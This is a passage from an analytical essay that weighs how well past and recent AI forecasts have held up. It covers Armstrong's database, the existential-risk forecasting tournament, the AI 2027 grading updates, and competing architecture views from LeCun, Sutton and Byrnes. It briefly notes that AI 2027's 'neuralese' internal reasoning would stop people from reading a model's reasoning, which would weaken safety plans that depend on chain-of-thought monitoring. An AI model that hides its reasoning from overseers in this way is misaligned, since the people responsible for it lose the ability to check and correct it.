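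Armstrong and his co-authors found an older case of an outsider doing better. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, who included some of the best computer scientists alive, proposed that ten men could make a significant advance on problems such as language in one summer. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, predicted that the programs of the day would fail to handle ambiguity and context. Dreyfus was far more accurate about the following decades, although there had been more reason to trust the organisers. He was wrong in the longer run, because he thought digital computers might be close to their limit.

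One reader of Armstrong's post announcing the paper objected that it included Dreyfus only because he had turned out to be partly right. Another replied that the Dartmouth proposal was just as famous for being wrong. Both points are fair, and five famous cases can't show how often outsiders beat experts.

### Larger samples

The same paper also draws on a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 contained dates. Leaving out those after 2100, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, and more than a third were 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. The paper reports that experts and non-experts made almost the same predictions.

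That last finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so several people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong divided the data again.

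| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The numbers are small, but the groups clearly differed. People who worked on general AI expected it sooner, perhaps because they knew more or because optimists chose the work.

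Kurzweil's record suggests that a forecaster's method can be more reliable than their judgement. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of 172 statements about 2009 from his 1999 book, and judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. In his own reviews, Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that Kurzweil's trends in computing deserve more trust than his judgement, and more generally that explicit models predict better than expert intuition. However, Cotra's report shows that one bad parameter can make a model's forecast useless.

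The best recent evidence comes from a 2022 tournament whose 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers. Four of these questions are about AI, and the table shows the probability each group gave the actual outcome.

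| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Under the surprise rule from the first section, the specialists scored six bits better than the superforecasters, equivalent to odds of 64 to one. That overstates the difference, because the four results all depend on the same progress in language models and so are hardly independent. Still, both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, were further off.

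Optimism about technology didn't reliably help elsewhere. The specialists expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat formulas that assumed no change or continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but did not clearly beat the trend formula.

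These results complicate Aaronson's lesson. Assuming no change works well for many questions, which may be why sensible people rely on it. It failed for AI because computing power and test scores had been rising for years. A forecaster who extended those trends would have expected more change than one who assumed current levels would hold.

Most reviews of older futurists conclude that computing is easier to predict than other fields, though they differ on the overall record. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), the researcher Richard Albright had eight experts independently grade 100 technology forecasts from the 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields.

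Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, picked the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for reasons other than accurate forecasts. He concluded that they had done about as well as a thoughtful person does at most things. The programmer Dan Luu thought a different set of futurists had a bad record. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%, and blamed Kaku's habit of treating quantum technology, computers and biotechnology as solutions to every problem. Luu rated John Naisbitt, who looked for trends in newspapers, as more accurate in general than nearly all the others, although Naisbitt's forecasts were too vague to score as a percentage.

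### Which explanations survive

Eighteen blueprints are too few to tell many possible causes apart. If a researcher tested ten irrelevant traits of the authors, each with a 5% chance of seeming to matter, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would seem to matter. The sample also over-represents famous texts, and the later ones are famous partly because they were right.

The effect of the date is large enough to hold up despite this, and its cause is obvious. The case for trend extrapolation also holds up, because the method did well in samples unrelated to these authors. It predicts computing power and test performance well, but it can't predict which components a system will have. For example, Moravec's curve implied nothing about chains of thought, and Legg's choice of algorithms was mostly wrong.

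Next-step reasoning is the most promising explanation for who got the parts right, but the evidence for it is weak. Of the six blueprints from GPT-3 onwards, the three with the highest totals came from people who reasoned one step at a time from a working language model, at least for the parts they got right. Three blueprints picked at random from the six would be the top three one time in twenty. That would be modest support even if someone had chosen the trait in advance, but the method attracted attention only after Kokotajlo had succeeded with it. Even his account of how he reasoned in 2021 comes from a 2026 interview with Collier, when he already knew the result.

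## How far should today's forecasts about AI architecture be trusted?

Forecasts that today's systems will gain one more part deserve moderate trust, because such forecasts did fairly well between 2020 and 2026. Forecasts that a new design will replace language models deserve less, even if the forecaster is right about what language models lack. Both kinds are now common, and some forecasters make both.

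### Five views of what comes next

The simplest forecast is that present methods will keep working. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, named four sources of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking before an answer, and better scaffolds. He expected all four to keep producing gains through 2028. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed that forecast in October and found that so far they had. A stronger forecast is that these four will be enough to build a machine that can do any intellectual job. The other forecasters deny this or think something more will be needed.

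In *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues expected language models to remain the base of the system but to gain two features. In their scenario, an imaginary company called OpenBrain starts training its model continuously in January 2027, updating the weights every day. In March 2027 its engineers let the model reason in internal states, which they call "neuralese", as well as in text.

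A current model can use its internal results from earlier tokens, but each layer can use only those from a similar depth in the network. A result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. By comparison, 5,000 internal numbers at 16 bits each could carry 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as many, although a model would probably use only a fraction of that.

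Pretraining is fast because the whole text is known in advance, so the computer can process all its tokens at once. If each step depended on the internal state from the step before, pretraining would be slower because the computer would have to process the tokens in order. People would also lose the ability to read the model's reasoning.

Yann LeCun considers large language models a dead end, Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He repeated his argument in a speech in Seoul on 12 October 2026, covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, he said, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere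 or a robot that can do a new task without training. He accepts that language models are very good at code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but argues that most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict than text.

LeCun wants a world model, a network that predicts what an action will do. In a September lecture reported by 雷峰网 in *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), he dismissed the idea of predicting pixels. A network that tries to predict every pixel of a video spends much of its effort on details like the movement of leaves. His alternative, called JEPA, has an encoder *E* that turns a scene into a short list of numbers, and a predictor *P* that works only with those lists. If *x* is the scene now, *a* an action and *y* the scene afterwards, training reduces

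‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖².

The encoder could reduce the error to zero by turning every scene into the same list of numbers, so the training also has to keep the lists varied. To choose its actions, the system tests possible sequences in the predictor and picks the one that ends nearest to its goal. This is much like Leo Gao's planning loop, except that his uses sentences instead of lists of numbers. According to Tech Times, preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 gave the training target a firmer mathematical basis but found that existing models of this kind are still brittle.

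Richard Sutton, a co-author of "Reward is enough", objects to the source of the data. In April 2025 he and David Silver argued that AI was entering an "era of experience", in which agents would learn from long streams of their own actions. Their rewards would come more from measurable results, such as a heart rate or an exam mark, than from people's opinions of an answer. That September Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model has no goal in the outside world and doesn't learn when events contradict it. He doubted that adding experience to such a model was a good approach.

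Steven Byrnes expects language models to be overtaken by an AI built on a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. In 2019 he had correctly described a general AI that is trained by prediction and then locked so that it no longer changes. In his later essay *Foom and Doom 1*, he argues that the human cortex, which learns languages, mathematics and driving within one lifetime, proves that a fairly simple learning algorithm can do all of these things. One reader replied that biological networks can't carry out the standard training calculation of artificial ones in the usual way, so researchers might not recognise the brain's algorithm if they saw it. Another pointed to the rapid growth in computing power and research spending, and noted that a new method could build on language models even if they aren't enough by themselves.

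### The missing ability

*AI 2027*, Sutton, Byrnes and Patel agree that today's systems lack the important ability to keep learning on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that AI's use outside programming is limited because it lacks necessary abilities, and he rejects the common explanation that companies are just slow to adopt new technology. He expects general AI within a decade or two.

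They disagree about whether developers can add this ability to a language model. Byrnes has argued that training a system to imitate a learner doesn't produce a learner. A model trained on essays by people who know calculus can write such essays, but the essays don't contain the brain changes that would let their writers learn the next subject. Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated this argument in 2026. One pointed out that developers now train models by reward as well as by imitation, and suspected that the obstacle was commercial, because each customer would need a separate copy of the model that would lose what it had learned whenever the developer released a better version. That reader also quoted Byrnes as saying that his argument doesn't settle whether developers could turn later training into real continual learning, although he believes they can't.

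Another reader considered a poor version of such a system, one that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person. Someone would have to demonstrate a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten, and no customer would bother. The system might improve for years without being useful, then become useful fairly suddenly, so its absence from products in 2026 is weak evidence about how close researchers are.

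### What researchers told the surveys

People who argue that the field doubts language models usually cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. It accompanied the work of a panel of 24 researchers, who found current systems weak in areas including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

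The question behind the 76% figure asked about scaling up current approaches of all kinds. Someone who expected language models to succeed after one more invention could truthfully have answered "unlikely", and so could a follower of LeCun. The figure is evidence against the idea that size alone will be enough, which few developers now believe anyway, but it doesn't show that 76% of researchers expect a different kind of system.

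Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31%, about 147 people, answered the questions about AI with a physical body. Three-quarters of them agreed that a body is important for the future of AI research, but AAAI warns that people interested in the topic were more likely to answer. The same bias may affect the answers to the question about general AI.

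A larger survey, from December 2024, asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The median answer shows how badly researchers as a group underestimated what pretrained networks with reward training could do, though the question wasn't about architecture. The AAAI survey took place at about the same time, before most of that progress, so its 76% figure is weak evidence of what the same people would answer now.

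### How recent forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario *AI 2027* several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

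The 65% depends on how the graders combined the results. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. Counting the fifteen predictions individually gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them are about computing power, where the scenario did well. The graders sensibly preferred to average by category, because computing power is easier to foresee than what it will achieve, but they were grading their own predictions.

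The graders also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace. It had predicted that in mid-2025 agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and that coding agents would begin to change programming. The graders gave themselves little credit for describing how companies train models to follow written principles, since companies were already doing this when the scenario was written. They had expected OpenBrain to lead its rivals by three to nine months, but found a gap of at most two months between the leading American companies.

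Two later updates raised the estimated pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario's section for early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up well, but in the next section the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, which hadn't happened. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that one important quantity, the speed-up in AI progress due to AI, was ahead of the scenario. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, roughly 2^0.8, which the scenario reaches five months later.

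Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. By the rule from the first section, that is more than 4.6 bits of surprise. If the estimate is right, three people who had studied this quantity more closely than almost anyone were badly wrong about it a few months ahead. But METR's range for the total acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times, so better measurements may reduce the surprise.

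Their dates have moved accordingly. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029 in February 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November they all expected an AI that does research better than the best human team to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

A simple model from the August update helps explain why such dates move so easily. Suppose AI makes programmers twice as fast, the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and full automation corresponds to twenty times the unaided speed. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in the spring of 2028. AI Futures Project also derives a doubling time of about three and a half months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would move the date to late 2027. As in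 Ajeya Cotra's report, the forecast depends heavily on a single growth rate.

None of this yet tests the scenario's predictions about architecture. Daily training and internal reasoning appear in its chapters for early 2027, and nearly all the predictions graded so far concern methods that companies already used in April 2025. Their good record is evidence that those methods kept working, as Todd also predicted they would.

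### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. A scorecard from mid-2026 rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. One of those on track was that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, with half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) coming from better algorithms. That is close to the growth measured in the review of Cotra's report.

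Aschenbrenner was clearly wrong about open models, which he expected to fade because the leading companies would keep their best algorithms secret. Instead, Chinese developers published strong open models, with new design ideas of their own, within months of the best closed ones. Some readers of the scorecard objected that the best models are still closed, and that rivals may have caught up partly by training on the closed models' output. Both points may be true, but if rivals can catch up that way, keeping algorithms secret doesn't protect a company for long. Gwern Branwen had made a similar mistake about OpenAI's rivals in 2020.

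Grading a forecast before its deadline can also mislead. In March 2026 another scorecard called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, since he had predicted $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026 and the most generous figure was $60 billion. By July, Todd reports, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. That isn't a clear hit if the prediction was about one company, but the gap had narrowed a great deal in four months. Claude did much of the research for both scorecards, so their verdicts also depend on a language model's reading of the evidence.

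Todd's own forecasts were also better on methods than on numbers. He was right that the four sources of progress would last. But in August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He attributes part of the error to thinking in percentage points. On a test like this, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

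### Steps from a working system

The older blueprints suggest asking how many untested steps lie between a forecast and something that already works.

| Forecast | Nearest working system | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods continue | The agents of 2026 | Nothing new in kind |
| Weights that change daily | Cursor's coding model, updated every few hours | The same for a general model, without damage to older abilities |
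| Reasoning in internal states | Small research models | An affordable way to train it at full size |
| World models replace text prediction | Models that predict short videos or guide simple robots | Breadth, long-range planning and a source of goals |
| Learning mainly from experience | Game-playing programs | A way to earn the first rewards without human text |
| A simple brain-like algorithm | The brain | The algorithm |

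A forecast quickly becomes less certain as the number of steps grows. If each step has a 70% chance of going as described, a five-step forecast has only a 17% chance of being right throughout. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario likewise became less accurate with each year that the graders checked.

Components also did better than complete designs. Gao's text memory, OpenCog's evolved programs and Jeff Clune's generated environments all came into use, while the full plans they belonged to did not. If LeCun's work follows the same pattern, its most likely success is a predictor like his attached to a language model that controls a robot. His predictor would then be useful, but he would be wrong that it must replace text prediction.

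This pattern comes from a period when one design kept outperforming the others, though. Reasoning one step ahead from current systems works until the underlying design changes, and it doesn't help predict that change. In 2010 the best image-recognition programs relied on features that engineers had designed by hand. Someone reasoning one step ahead from those programs would have predicted better features and missed the neural networks that replaced such programs two years later.

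Another reason not to rely too heavily on the record is that few of the earlier alternatives had enough money for a fair test. With a billion dollars, LeCun can at least test whether his design works at a moderate size.

Some of these forecasts still deserve more trust than others. Readers can reasonably be confident that the leading systems at the end of 2027 will still contain a large pretrained network, use tools and keep notes as text. Daily weight changes and internal reasoning are plausible additions, but the past record does not justify much more than even odds on either by a particular year. A complete replacement would be surprising by 2028 but much less surprising by 2035, because the record covers only a few years and cannot support a forecast that far ahead.

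### When AI does the research

Forecasts may also go out of date faster than they used to. If AI now makes research move 1.7 times as fast, a forecast that would once have stayed useful for two years would now last about fourteen months.

Automated research could speed up the replacement of transformers or help improve them. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) predicts that transformers will not lead to transformative AI but will speed up the search for the architecture that does, perhaps within two to ten years. However, a team of agents can test a thousand small changes to an existing model and measure each one within hours, while a new kind of learner may need years of work before it outperforms existing models. Automated research may therefore improve transformers faster than it develops alternatives. There is little evidence yet about which effect is larger.

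### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, that general AI isn't necessarily far away even if it needs a new paradigm. People who say it does usually conclude that it is far away.

He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if the last breakthrough came *T* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

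*t* / (*T* + *t*).

Alexander dates the transformer to nine years ago, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to sixteen years ago, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. He thinks the real wait will be shorter because there are far more researchers than before and AI is beginning to help them.

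The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the next advance as important as the transformer is more than 27 years away. Its estimates depend on which past breakthrough you count from. Alexander's list includes chain of thought, dated to 2024, and the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network he dates to 1967. Counting from chain of thought gives a 25% chance of an equal advance within eight months, while counting from the perceptron gives the same chance within twenty years. The formula also doesn't show that the next breakthrough will be the one general AI needs. If general AI needs two unrelated advances as important as the transformer, the chance of getting both within three years is about 6%.

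He also argues, without relying on the formula, that new methods have mattered because they let scaling continue after more computing power stopped improving an older method's results. While language models keep improving, the leading companies have no reason to pursue anything else. If progress stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying existing proposals, after which scaling will resume. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went into building up computing power, which the companies now have.

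A few months may be optimistic, since it assumes a workable proposal is already available and suits existing data centres. A model that learns separately for each customer, for example, would be much more expensive to run than one set of weights shared by millions. But Alexander is right that a change of method need not cause a long delay, a view supported by the quick spread of reasoning models after late 2024.

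But his argument only supports forecasts of what AI will be able to do, not of how it will be built. If scaling resumes after every change of method, a forecaster can extend the trend in ability without knowing what the next system will consist of. Cotra's and Moravec's calculations both work this way. The argument doesn't help anyone who needs to know the design, for instance because a safety plan depends on reading a model's chain of thought.

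### Observations that would decide it

LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes have not committed to dates as near as those in *AI 2027*, so two uneventful years would be only slight evidence against their views. The tests below are strict enough that each result would change the odds that these forecasts are right.

| Forecast | By | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough | End of 2027 | An agent with fixed weights and written reasoning succeeds on 75% of the Remote Labor Index | The best such agent is still below 50% |
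| Learning during use (*AI 2027*) | June 2027 | A leading general model's weights change at least daily | Every leading general model still goes weeks between versions |
| Reasoning in internal states (*AI 2027*) | End of 2027 | A leading open-weight model carries its reasoning forward as internal numbers | All of them still reason only in text |
| World models (LeCun) | End of 2028 | A robot that plans with such a model learns new household tasks in a few hours, ahead of rivals built on language models | Robots built on language models do it first |
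| Experience (Sutton) | End of 2028 | An agent trained without human text does ordinary paid computer work | Every capable agent still starts from human text |
| Brain-like algorithm (Byrnes) | End of 2028 | A new learner matches language models on many subjects with under 1% of their data | A language model does AI research better than the best human teams |

The date for internal reasoning allows for secrecy, because *AI 2027* puts the change in March 2027 and a closed company might not announce it. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months and come with technical reports, so a method that worked well at a closed company should appear in those reports by the end of 2027.

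The Remote Labor Index is a weaker test than it appears in the table. Its projects are separate jobs, so an agent could pass most of them and still be unable to learn a company's business over a year. A better test would give an agent the same job for six months, with and without its notes, and check whether it improves as much as a new employee. If the agent can do so by using notes, the case for changing its weights becomes much weaker.

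Byrnes disagrees most directly with Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues expect trends in today's models to lead, in 2027, to AI that outperforms the best human researchers, while Byrnes expects those models to fall short without a different way of learning. If such a system arrives on time, who was right will depend on whether it is still a language model.
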